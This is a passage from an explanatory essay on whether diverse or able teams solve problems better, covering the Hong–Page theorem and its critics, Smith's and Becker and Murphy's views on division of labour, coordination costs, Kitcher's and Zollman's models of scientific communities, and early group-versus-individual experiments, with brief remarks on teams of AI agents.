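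The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, illustrates the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six kinds of agent, with face 1 as the best. Fifty rolls form the random team, which almost certainly includes every kind, since the chance of missing any given face is about 1 in 9,000. Another 10,000 rolls form the pool. About 1,667 of these land on face 1, so the best 50 agents in the pool are all copies of agent 1. The theorem therefore compares a team containing all six kinds of agent with a team containing only the best kind.

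### Is the proof sound?

Thompson showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. In her counterexample, four solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best agent can get from *a* to *d* but is stuck at *b* and *c*. A second agent moves from *b* to *c*, and a third moves from *c* to *b*. Some agent can therefore always move from *b* or *c*, as the diversity condition requires, but these moves don't improve the solution because *b* and *c* have the same value. All three agents together do no better than the best one alone. Thompson repaired the theorem by requiring that no two solutions have equal value.

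Page replied in 2015 that his 2007 book already required somebody to find a better solution, not merely a different one. Romaniega objects that the book contains no such wording. It requires only that no solution short of the best is a "local optimum" for everybody. The 2004 paper defines that term in two ways. Its description of the model defines a local optimum as a solution from which an agent sees nothing of higher value, which would rule out Thompson's example. Its proof of the theorem defines it as a place where an agent's search can end, which would still allow the example, but the repair is easy under either definition.

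Romaniega also found that Hong and Page were wrong to say there must be a single best agent if all solutions differ in value. Suppose four solutions are worth 20, 30, 50 and 100. One agent can turn a 20 or a 30 into a 50 but cannot improve a 50. Another can turn a 50 into a 100 but cannot improve a 20 or a 30. Each averages 62.5 across the four starting points, and together they always reach 100, so no random team can outperform them. The theorem still holds because it assumes a unique best agent. Exact ties like this are rare, but the example shows that two top performers can make up for each other's weaknesses.

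The proof is valid when values are distinct and there is a unique best agent. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Daniel Kuehn defended it in 2017. He accepted that the theorem needs a condition about ties, but argued that Thompson's other objections do not significantly undermine the way political theorists use the result. Reijula and Kuorikoski also accept the proof but consider its conclusion weak. It shows that the random team wins for some team size and pool size, but not whether 20 people chosen from 1,000 applicants would be such a case.

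Thompson's best-known criticism is that the corrected theorem is trivial. If the whole population together always succeeds, and the best agent alone sometimes fails, then the population obviously does better. Romaniega reduces the theorem to this statement, without copies or random draws. The proof is still valid, since every proof draws out what its assumptions contain. But these assumptions contain almost the whole conclusion, so anyone who wants to apply the theorem has to show that they hold.

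### Randomness or diversity?

The theorem gives the simulations little support, because Thompson showed that a random ring usually breaks the diversity condition. On a ring of 2,000 positions where agents can look up to 20 positions ahead, an agent at the second-best position can improve only if the best position is among the next 20, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise no agent in the population can improve from there, just as no agent with steps of up to five could improve from position 8 in the small ring.

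Thompson's own simulation also showed the random teams winning, but she attributed this to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can make an algorithm more effective. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, teams with the highest possible diversity should do better still. She built several such teams, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also pointed out that "diversity" was only a label for how much two lists of numbers differ, and that someone could call the same quantity "hostility" and conclude that teams should hire people who dislike each other.

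In a 2019 reply, which Grim and colleagues summarise, Daniel Singer argued that diverse teams clearly beat random ones when diversity is measured in some other ways. Hong and Page's measure poorly predicts whether agents get stuck in the same places. It counts agents (3, 1) and (1, 3) as completely different, although they use the same steps and stop at the same positions. A team of ten agents, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2), would score 100% for diversity while using only 10 of the 20 available step sizes, whereas a random team would use about 16.

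Grim, Singer and colleagues looked instead at how many different step sizes a team has. Teams they built to cover as many sizes as possible did significantly better than random teams, which is strong evidence against Thompson's explanation. Random teams do well in this model because they bring many different steps, and a planner who knows the available steps can assemble such a team without any randomness.

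### From copies to colleagues

The remaining objections concern how people use the result. Hong and Page introduced it with the example of an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must decide whether to hire 20 of the highest scorers or 20 at random. Thompson objected that the theorem cannot settle this choice, because it requires an unlimited supply of copies of each applicant and assumes that copies achieve nothing extra by working together. In her example, ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

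Romaniega removes such conditions one at a time. If the pool has no duplicates, the 20 best applicants are 20 different people, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they get stuck in the same places. If copies of an agent can divide the work or continue from where another copy stopped, a team of the best can improve as it grows, and the random team may never overtake it.

Whether the best applicants in a real pool think alike is an empirical question. Page considers it likely when the pool is large. But with only 15 candidates, he writes in his book, he expects the best ten to outperform a random ten, because the best ten from such a small pool will still differ in how they think.

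The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the theorem to argue for democracy. She writes that a random group of people who think differently can do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega replies that the theorem assumes that the group of Einsteins is weak, because it counts any number of them as one. He also finds it implausible that, under the same conditions, a large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously. Landemore herself writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

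Agreement about values is another demanding condition. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a paper about models of scientific communities, argues that scientists who study the same approach may disagree about how good it is. If one engineer wants a cheaper bridge and another wants a more beautiful one, each may regard the other's improvement as a step backwards, so a relay between them has no agreed direction.

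Others have cited the result to support demographic diversity, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces. The model varies only the agents' methods of search, so it cannot show how much search methods differ by race or sex. Hong and Page take the link between demographic diversity and diversity of method seriously, but warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

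Romaniega built a rival theorem, in which "ability trumps diversity", to show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. No member of his ability team ever makes a solution worse, and all its members know the right answer from certain starting points. His diversity team has a wider range of approaches, but one member makes one particular solution worse. He also allows disagreement, so the discussion ends if one member changes a solution and another changes it straight back. The ability team always reaches the best solution, while the diversity team sometimes ends in deadlock.

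Romaniega says that his theorem has no social content either. The ability team still needs variety, so the theorem does not show that variety is dispensable. Except where everyone knows the answer, the team must have, for every solution short of the best, some member who can improve it, much as Hong and Page's diversity condition requires. The diversity team lacks a guarantee that every member's changes are improvements. Real teams lack this guarantee too, which is a good reason not to apply Hong and Page's theorem to them directly.

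### When skill carries over

The simulations do not rely on copies of the same problem solver, as the theorem does, so they remain the better evidence that diversity can outweigh ability. Grim and colleagues repeated them with teams of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of the rings. But the researchers questioned whether the members of the losing team were experts.

An expert should do well on more than one problem. Someone who guesses the code of one padlock has no advantage with the next, whereas a locksmith does. On one of Grim and colleagues' random rings, all nine of the best agents used steps of 4 and 12. On the next two rings, none of the best agents used either step. Across 100 rings, each of the 12 step sizes appeared in 20% to 30% of the top agents, close to the 25% expected by chance. The best agents on a random ring are lucky, so beating them shows little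 about the value of expertise.

Grim and colleagues represented expertise by making neighbouring solutions similar in value. They set random values only at scattered positions and joined them with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between these positions. A ring with a high factor looks like a range of hills, and an agent can make steady progress by climbing.

Once the rings were smoother, an agent's score on one ring began to predict its score on another. At a smoothing factor of 4, nearly all the top agents used a step of 1, which is good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12, which can cross a valley. Above that factor, teams of the best agents outperformed random teams by a small but consistent margin. At a factor of 6, for example, teams of the best agents scored 0.760 and random teams scored 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

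Diversity regained its advantage when Grim and colleagues changed other parts of the model. At a smoothing factor of 8, teams of the best agents did better when the longest possible step was 12, but random teams did better when it was 24. As a rough rule, random teams did better once the longest possible step was at least three times the smoothing factor. The best agents tend to share the same few steps, so a team of them leaves more steps unused when there are more to choose from.

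The way a team works also matters. Hong and Page reported that their findings did not seem to depend on whether members searched in turn or at the same time. Grim and colleagues tested a tournament, in which all members search from the same position and the best position anyone finds becomes the next starting point. The random team won the tournament on many of the smoother rings where the best agents had won the relay.

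Smaller teams gained more from the best agents, and larger teams from random ones. In many respects, teams that mixed the two did better than teams of either kind alone. This fits Hong and Page's remark that the ideal team would be made up of people who are both able and diverse.

### Problems with a structure to exploit

In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski gave ability a role in a different way. They kept the random ring but added a staircase, a sequence of positions with rising values that an agent can climb only with the right step sizes. If the stairs are 5 and 12 positions apart, an agent with both step sizes can keep climbing, while an agent with neither has to rely on luck. The number of different step sizes a staircase requires measures the problem's complexity.

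On staircases that needed three different steps, teams of the best agents generally beat random teams. Their lead shrank as the teams grew, and beyond ten members there was no significant difference. Random teams had a slight advantage when the staircase needed many different steps and the team was large. One likely reason is that an agent with only three steps cannot climb a more complex staircase alone, so members have to combine their methods. A large random team is likely to have all the steps required.

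Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested the model that Hong and Page used in 2001 and Page often uses to explain his ideas. A solution in this model is a row of yes-or-no decisions, and an agent's heuristics determine which decisions it can reverse together. The researchers gave the solutions random values, as in the ring simulations. Random teams and teams of the best agents did about equally well when each search began at a random point and the order of the heuristics varied. The best agents had a strong advantage only when the team started where they had been tested and used its heuristics in a fixed order, so on random values their skill was again tied to one particular situation.

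They used the same model to check how often a new member adds more than the previous one did, which Hong and Page had proved possible. This happened 23% of the time in teams of three and 12% in teams of eight, so an extra method usually added less than the one before. A manager who knows nothing about how methods combine therefore cannot assume that an unusual recruit will add more than an able one.

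The difficulty of the problem matters in other models too. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Reijula simulated scientists who explore a landscape of possible approaches and can learn from one another. Cognitive diversity helped only when the problems were difficult enough.

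## Theory: dividing the work and paying for coordination

Each member of a Hong and Page team searches the whole problem, whereas in most workplaces people split a job into parts and each person does only some of them. A group can produce far more this way than its members could separately, but fitting the parts together uses up some of the gain.

### The pin factory

The best-known example comes from *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about 18 operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it, and grinding the top to receive the head. Smith had seen a small factory where ten men shared these operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought an untrained man working alone could not make 20 pins in a day, and perhaps not one. On those figures, each man in the factory was at least 240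 times as productive.

The comparison favours the factory, because Smith's lone worker has never learned the trade. It would be fairer to use a trained pin-maker who did all 18 operations himself, but Smith gives no figure for one. His figures for nail-making allow a closer comparison. A blacksmith who had never made nails could produce 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them as a sideline could produce 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Specialising therefore made the boys more than twice as productive as an experienced part-timer. Each boy carried out every step himself, from working the bellows to forging the head, so this gain came from practising a single trade, not from dividing the steps among several people.

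Smith gave three reasons why dividing labour raises output: skill, saved time and better tools. People become quicker at an operation they repeat all day. They also save the time lost in changing tasks. A weaver who keeps a small farm has to walk between the loom and the field, and Smith thought that even within one workshop people "saunter" when they turn to something new. Finally, people who concentrate on one operation are likely to find an easier way of doing it. Smith told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy wanted to play with his friends, so he tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine that would work it for him.

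Smith credited specialists with only some inventions. Other machines, he wrote, came from people whose trade was to observe everything, and who could therefore combine ideas from very different fields. He also saw that some work, such as farming, is hard to divide, because ploughing, sowing and reaping fall in different seasons and nobody can do just one of them all year.

### Skill that can be copied

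Smith's workers learn slowly, and each has to learn for himself. If a man spends ten years learning to grind pins well, his replacement has to start almost from the beginning. The owner of an AI system, by contrast, can copy it with everything it has learned.

Suppose an AI system learns all 18 operations and its owner then runs ten copies of it. The copies are equally skilled at each operation, so skill gives the owner no reason to keep one drawing wire and another grinding. The copies might still divide the learning. Each could practise a few operations, and if the owner could merge what they learned, every copy would know all 18. Specialists would remain useful only if one system could not master all the operations as well as several systems could master a few each.

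An AI system does not idle when it switches tasks, but it may have to read new documents before starting the next one. Running a separate copy for each task avoids some of that rereading. Better tools would help an AI system as much as they help people. At least one copy would have to study an operation closely enough to improve it, but the owner could then give the improvement to all the other copies at once.

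An AI that learns once and then copies itself would have much less need to divide labour to become skilled. It would divide labour mainly to finish sooner, since its copies could work side by side.

### Why people stop specialising

Smith believed that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. A village does not need a full-time pin grinder, but a large city might. Becker and Murphy (1992) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists and the general stock of knowledge usually matter more.

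Becker and Murphy point out that a large city has many paediatricians and translators with almost the same skills. If market size were the limit on specialisation, these people would keep narrowing their work until each had no competitors. Becker and Murphy also question Adam Smith's example of the pin factory. England had several such factories, so their owners could have merged them and divided the work further. If they did not because merging would have cost more than it gained, then coordination limited the division of labour even in Smith's example.

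Their model has a team of *n* workers who begin with identical abilities and share equally all the tasks needed to make one product. When the team doubles, each member has half as many tasks and twice as much time for each. Members can spend part of that time getting better at the task, so output on each task more than doubles. Output per member therefore grows with the size of the team:

*B* = *K* × *n*^θ.

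Here θ measures how much time spent on learning a task raises output, and *K* rises with the general knowledge that workers bring to their learning. Coordination also has a cost per member, which grows with the team:

*C* = λ × *n*^β.

The team should add members as long as the next one raises *B* by more than *C*. Setting the two increases equal gives the best size,

*n* = (θ*K* / βλ)^(1/(β − θ)),

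provided that β is larger than θ, so that costs eventually overtake benefits. The table works this out for θ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| General knowledge (*K*) | Coordination cost (λ) | Best team size | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

The formula does not include market size. With the values in the top row, a village with only ten workers would put them all in one team and produce 21.6 each, so market size limits the team. A town with 25 workers can form a team of the best size, and a city of a million does best with many teams of 25.

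Becker and Murphy use paediatricians to show how coordination costs limit specialisation. A doctor who treated only one childhood illness would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Specialists are therefore more common for conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Specialisation increased as medical knowledge grew. Probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American doctors in the late twentieth.

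These examples fit the theory but do not test it against Smith's. Becker and Murphy concede that paediatricians who seem interchangeable may differ in quality or serve separate neighbourhoods, so market size could still be what limits specialization. Their argument is strongest where many specialists plainly offer the same service to the same customers.

Becker and Murphy's coordination costs include familiar process losses, such as members who shirk because they receive only a small share of what the team produces. They also include misleading messages, breakdowns when one part arrives late, and members who withhold an essential part to demand more for it. Prices can reduce some of these costs. Becker and Murphy extend Hayek's argument by adding that people also decide what to learn according to what it will earn them, so fewer people will specialize in an economy that coordinates specialists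 badly.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect AI groups to avoid most of the coordination overhead that human groups face. They argue that different AI models do not irritate one another, and that the computation needed to coordinate them is manageable and often negligible. Removing personal friction would lower λ, but agents still have to write and read messages, and some steps still have to wait for others. Singer and Garzino Demo do not measure this overhead, and experiments on AI teams have found it to be substantial in some cases.

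### How many workers are too many?

Coordination can set a limit even when the workers are free, honest and equally skilled. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours. Twenty of those hours are sequential, meaning that nobody else can usefully work at the same time, and the other 80 split evenly among however many people there are. Each pair of workers also has to spend half an hour keeping their parts consistent, and this adds to the total time. With *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the job takes

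*T* = 20 + 80/*n* + 0.5 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 hours.

| Workers | Pairs | Hours to finish | Times faster than one worker | Times faster if coordination were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 43.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 40.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 190 | 119.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Six workers finish soonest. Going from six to ten saves just over five hours on the divided work but adds 15 hours of coordination. Twenty workers take longer than one person working alone.

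The last column follows Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, which gives the greatest speed-up possible when coordination costs nothing. If a share *s* of the job is sequential, *n* workers finish at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times faster than one. Here *s* is 0.2, so no number of workers can finish more than five times faster, because the 20 sequential hours always remain.

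A team can spend less time on coordination if each worker deals only with one coordinator, who also does a share of the work. A team of *n* then has *n* − 1 links to maintain instead of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. At half an hour per link, the best team size rises from six to 13, and a team of 13 finishes 3.1 times faster than one worker. This assumes that the coordinator can keep track of 12 colleagues without becoming a bottleneck.

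The comparison with a single worker also depends on how fast that worker is. Six people each working 40.8 hours use 245 hours of labour on a job that one person could do in 100. A single worker who was six times as fast would finish in under 17 hours, because speed shortens the sequential part as well and there is nobody to coordinate with. The team is worth hiring only if no such worker is available and the deadline matters more than the wage bill.

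### Specialists and generalists in simulation

Who should talk to whom depends on the task as well as on the number of workers. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents to find which arrangements suit which tasks. The agents were simple search procedures, not language models. Each team had 32 numbers to adjust, split equally among its members, and a formula scored the result from 0 to 1. Each agent changed its own numbers to try to improve the score, but it could see only those numbers and the numbers of the agents it was linked to.

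In this model, a specialist is an agent that can interpret few of the others, and a generalist can interpret many. Specialists have no extra skill, so the simulations leave out the gain that Smith's nail-makers got from practice. They test how much agents should attend to one another.

The researchers compared 18 patterns of links on 30 tasks, which differed in how much they involved four kinds of difficulty. Teams with many links spread evenly among their members did better at generating new solutions, choosing between options and coordinating interdependent actions. Teams with fewer links, in which a few generalists connected the specialists, did better at negotiating between competing objectives. Meluso and colleagues suggest that agents with many links may settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones. Teams in which everyone was linked to everyone else did worse at coordinating,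 and better at negotiating, than this trend predicts.

Averaged over all the tasks, the pattern of links made little difference, about 0.07 standard deviations. The effects for particular kinds of task were much larger, up to 1.84 standard deviations, but these figures combine the effect of the links with the effect of the kind of task.

A cleaner comparison comes from teams of eight, where Meluso and colleagues varied how far an agent could move each number in one step.

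| Range an agent can search per step | Specialists: score | Specialists: steps taken | Generalists: score | Generalists: steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 | 11 | 0.896 | 14 |
| ±1% | 0.937 | 76 | 0.873 | 59 |
| ±0.1% | 0.628 | 97 | 0.674 | 91 |

With a range of 10%, specialists that ignored one another scored higher and finished sooner than generalists. The paper's explanation is that each extra colleague gives an agent more to take into account, which makes a wide search harder. When agents could take only tiny steps, generalists did better because seeing more of the team's numbers helped them move in the right direction. At intermediate ranges, specialists were slower but found better solutions. The results were similar with two other search procedures, but partly reversed with agents that tried random changes.

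Meluso and colleagues compared teams only with other teams, not with a single agent controlling all 32 numbers. Their results can therefore help decide how to organise a group, but not whether to use a group at all.

### Betting on rival approaches

Pin makers know which operations produce a pin, but researchers often do not know which approach will work, so they also have to decide how many people should try each one. Kitcher (1990) pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a choice that is reasonable for each scientist can be bad for the group.

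He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so every chemist uses them, and the problem goes unsolved if only model-building can solve it.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between approach A and approach B. With *n* people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.7^*n*), and B with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.7^*n*). A's chance of success therefore stays below 70% and B's below 40%, and each new person closes 30% of the remaining gap to that limit. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing.

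| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68.0% | 0% | 68.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 67.2% | 12.0% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 66.0% | 20.4% | 72.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 64.2% | 26.3% | 73.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 61.8% | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.2% | 33.3% | 72.1% |

The best division puts seven people on A and three on B. The tenth person on A would add less than one percentage point to A's chance of success, but the same person working alone on B would give B a 12% chance. Kitcher found that dividing the effort helps when there are many researchers, when a few people are enough to give an approach a good try, or when the approaches do not differ too much in promise.

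A researcher who only wants to be on the successful project will choose A even if nine others are already there, because A would then have a 68% chance and B only 12%. Kitcher's historical examples are people who chose differently. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists' calculations seemed to rule out continental drift, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory. Kitcher suggests that geology was better off for his persistence, even if the evidence at the time made it unreasonable.

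The argument supports dividing the effort, but it does not require separate minds. Kitcher introduces the problem by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to projects, and such a ruler would send three people to B. One researcher with ten times as many hours could spend seven-tenths of them on A and the rest on B. Independent scientists have the harder task of reaching the same division without anyone in charge.

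### Credit for being first

Kitcher's solution relies on researchers' ambition. If researchers care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it, then a researcher's chance of the prize is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

With all ten people on A, each has a 6.8% chance. The first to move to B would be alone there, with a 12% chance, so somebody moves. The second to move raises their chance from 7.5% to 10.2%, and the third from 8.2% to 8.8%. A fourth would lower theirs from 9.2% to 7.6%, so the movement stops with seven on A and three on B. That is the best division for the community, so people who want fame have done better here than people who want only to be right.

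The match is partly luck, because it depends on Kitcher's assumption, made to keep the algebra simple, that the two approaches cannot both succeed. In this example both can succeed, so the researchers on B may have to share their success with a rival on A. If a coin toss decides which approach was first when both work, only one person moves to B. The community's chance of success is then 71.1%, which is a little over half of the possible improvement.

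A new approach may also need several people before it makes any progress. Kitcher showed that a community can then get stuck on its current approach, because nobody gains by being the first to leave it. A laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once, so Kitcher thought that some local autocracy might make science more flexible.

Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this seemingly harsh custom as a way of distributing scientists among research programmes to society's benefit. He argues that it draws more people to the most promising programme than rewarding each person's contribution would, while still leaving some for other programmes.

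Both arguments assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how likely it is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, removed these assumptions one at a time. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally rewarding projects, one of which needed more people to have a good chance of success. When the scientists could see what everyone was doing, they divided themselves much as Strevens had predicted. When they could see only half as far, most chose the easier project because they saw too few colleagues to realise how crowded it already was. At less than about 30% of the full distance, nobody worked on the harder project.

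Disagreement about how easy each project was did less damage, with between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists ending up on the wrong one. These simulations rewarded scientists for what they added to a project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that giving all the credit to the winner would make the crowding worse.

Rewarding scientists for being first also gives them little reason to check one another's results. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens overlooked this by assuming that published findings can generally be repeated. If the seven people on approach A announce a false success and nobody checks it, having three people on approach B adds nothing.

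Singer and Garzino Demo want to reward AI agents for taking different approaches, as science rewards successful contrarians. A company that runs all the agents may not need such rewards. It can act as Kitcher's monarch and assign three agents to B, if it has a reasonable idea of what B is worth.

### When less communication helps

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows from the start how promising each approach is. In reality, researchers learn this as results come in, and they tend to stop testing an approach that seems to be failing. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that sharing results more widely can therefore make a community less likely to find the truth.

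Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a model that originated with two economists. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, tests the one that currently looks better, and revises their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. If every scientist comes to believe the better method is worse, they all stop testing it and get no new evidence that could correct them. In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer links were more reliable in some settings, but they took longer to agree.

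In a simplified example, ten doctors each try a new treatment on 20 patients. The new treatment works 55% of the time, while the old one is known to work 50%. A doctor gives up the new treatment if it cures fewer than half of the patients whose results they have seen.

| | Each doctor sees only their own 20 patients | All doctors see all 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given doctor gives up the treatment | 25% | 7% |
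| Chance that all ten give it up | about 1 in a million | 7% |

Sharing makes each doctor more likely to be right, but it also leads them all to make the same mistakes, so there is a 7% chance that nobody continues with the better treatment. Doctors who share nothing avoid this, but the two or three who give up the better treatment never learn that they were wrong. A sparse network can do better than either, because some doctors continue testing after a misleading start and their results gradually reach the rest.

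This is consistent with Tran and Kiela's proof that extra evidence cannot harm an agent who uses it well. The doctors' 200 results are a better basis for choosing a treatment today. The problem arises afterwards, because the doctors' beliefs determine which evidence they collect next.

Zollman (2009) illustrated the danger with the history of peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers and others suspected excess stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a large study that appeared to show that no bacteria live in the human stomach, and for decades most researchers worked on acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial hypothesis in the 1980s, and doctors now know that *Helicobacter pylori* is the major cause. Zollman argued that somebody might have found the bacterium sooner if fewer researchers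 had heard of Palmer's result, or if some had been too stubborn to accept it.

Stubbornness and poor communication can each help a community, but Zollman warns that together they make disagreement last too long and leave the community worse off than either would alone (quoted in Concept Cartography's online note *transient diversity*). He wanted diversity to be transient, lasting long enough for people to test each hypothesis properly and then giving way to agreement.

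Later work has weakened both the example and the model. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, used digital textual analysis to study ulcer research before Palmer. They concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by the time he published. If so, the rapid spread of his result cannot have caused them to abandon it, and the case is poor evidence that scientists communicate too much.

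Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More*, 2017) varied the numbers in Zollman's model. They found that less communication helped only in a narrow range of hard problems, where the methods are almost equally good, each test is small and there are few researchers. The example of the ten doctors falls in that range. If the new treatment worked 65% of the time, or if there were 100 doctors, the chance that the first round of shared results would mislead them all would fall from 7% to less than 1 in 100,000. Sharing everything would then carry almost no risk and would save time.

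Even on hard problems, restricting communication is an indirect way to keep scientists testing alternatives. Zollman's scientists always test whatever currently looks best, and poor communication helps because it makes them disagree about what that is. A single agent that saw all 200 results could decide to give another hundred patients the doubtful treatment, because 200 patients are too few to settle a difference of five percentage points. Ten doctors who shared all their results could also agree that three of them should keep testing it.

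## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

The doctors in Zollman's model pass on every result to the colleagues they are linked to, but real people may forget a result, think it not worth mentioning, or never get the chance to speak. Since at least the 1920s, psychologists have studied how much this matters. They put some people in groups, have others work alone, and compare what the two produce.

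### Solving puzzles

Social scientists often cited a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) describes the first half of the study. Shaw divided a social psychology class into five groups of four and 21 students who worked alone, and gave them all the same three puzzles. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river in a boat that holds three, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. In another, missionaries and cannibals also cross a river, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. The third was to move a stack of three discs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

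| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Groups expected to solve it from members' ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted. Some of her evidence came from the second half of the study, which AI Impacts summarises. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected while working on them were wrong, and a suggestion was usually rejected by someone other than the person who had made it.

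Lorge and Solomon asked whether interaction was needed to explain the results. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often a group of four would include at least one person able to solve the puzzle alone. The formula is the same as for separate attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, where *p* is the share of individuals who succeeded. On two of the puzzles, the groups beat this estimate by a margin small enough to be due to chance. They clearly beat it only on the missionaries puzzle.

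The same explanation can account for the students' errors. On the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, while none of the five groups did. This could reflect error correction, but each group may simply have had a member who saw the right move. If 13 in 21 people make this mistake, four random people will all make it only about 15% of the time, and five groups of four will all include someone who gets the move right about 45% of the time.

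Lorge and Solomon also considered groups in which nobody could solve the whole puzzle alone. Suppose the puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. About 61% of groups of four would then have the skills to finish, close to the 60% Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit her result, so the match does not confirm their model. The model does show how members with complementary skills could solve a puzzle together even if being in a group improved nobody's own thinking, much as Hong and Page's agents continue where others got stuck.

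Shaw's groups did much better than the average student, but five groups are too few to tell whether they did better than the best of four students working separately. The advantage of groups also varied with the task. AI Impacts describes a 1938 study by Thorndike in which groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

Adding more people did not always help. Taylor and Faust (1952) had 105 students play twenty questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Some played alone, some in pairs and some in fours. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better overall than pairs. Students who played alone used the fewest person-minutes (minutes played multiplied by the number of players) per solution.

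### Beating the best of the same number

*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) made the stricter comparison that Shaw's data could not support. It tested how well groups of four discovered a rule, compared with sets of four people working separately. The groups were about as good as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, and as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses. This supports part of Shaw's explanation, because the groups were better at rejecting errors than at recognising the truth.

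Later experiments used a puzzle on which groups did even better. Each letter from A to J stands for a different digit, and the players have to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they write an expression such as C + F, learn its value in letters, and then test a guess about the code. If C + F equals HB, for example, H must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

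In an experiment on letters-to-numbers problems, 760 students worked alone or in groups of two to five, according to Scientific American. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) reports that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. They also wrote more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. Pairs did only about as well as two people working separately, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

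This is the strong synergy that groups in *The Task Space* achieved in only about a quarter of conditions. The puzzle suits groups because anyone who spots a contradiction can prove it to the others with simple arithmetic. A good idea therefore does not need a confident or popular person to support it. The experiment did not test a lone solver who had three times as long to think before each trial, so it does not show whether a group of three would beat one person given the group's combined working time.

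### Producing ideas

In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He recommended brainstorming, in which people say whatever occurs to them, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing. In the first test, in 1958, four people who worked separately for 12 minutes produced almost twice as many different ideas between them as four people who worked together.

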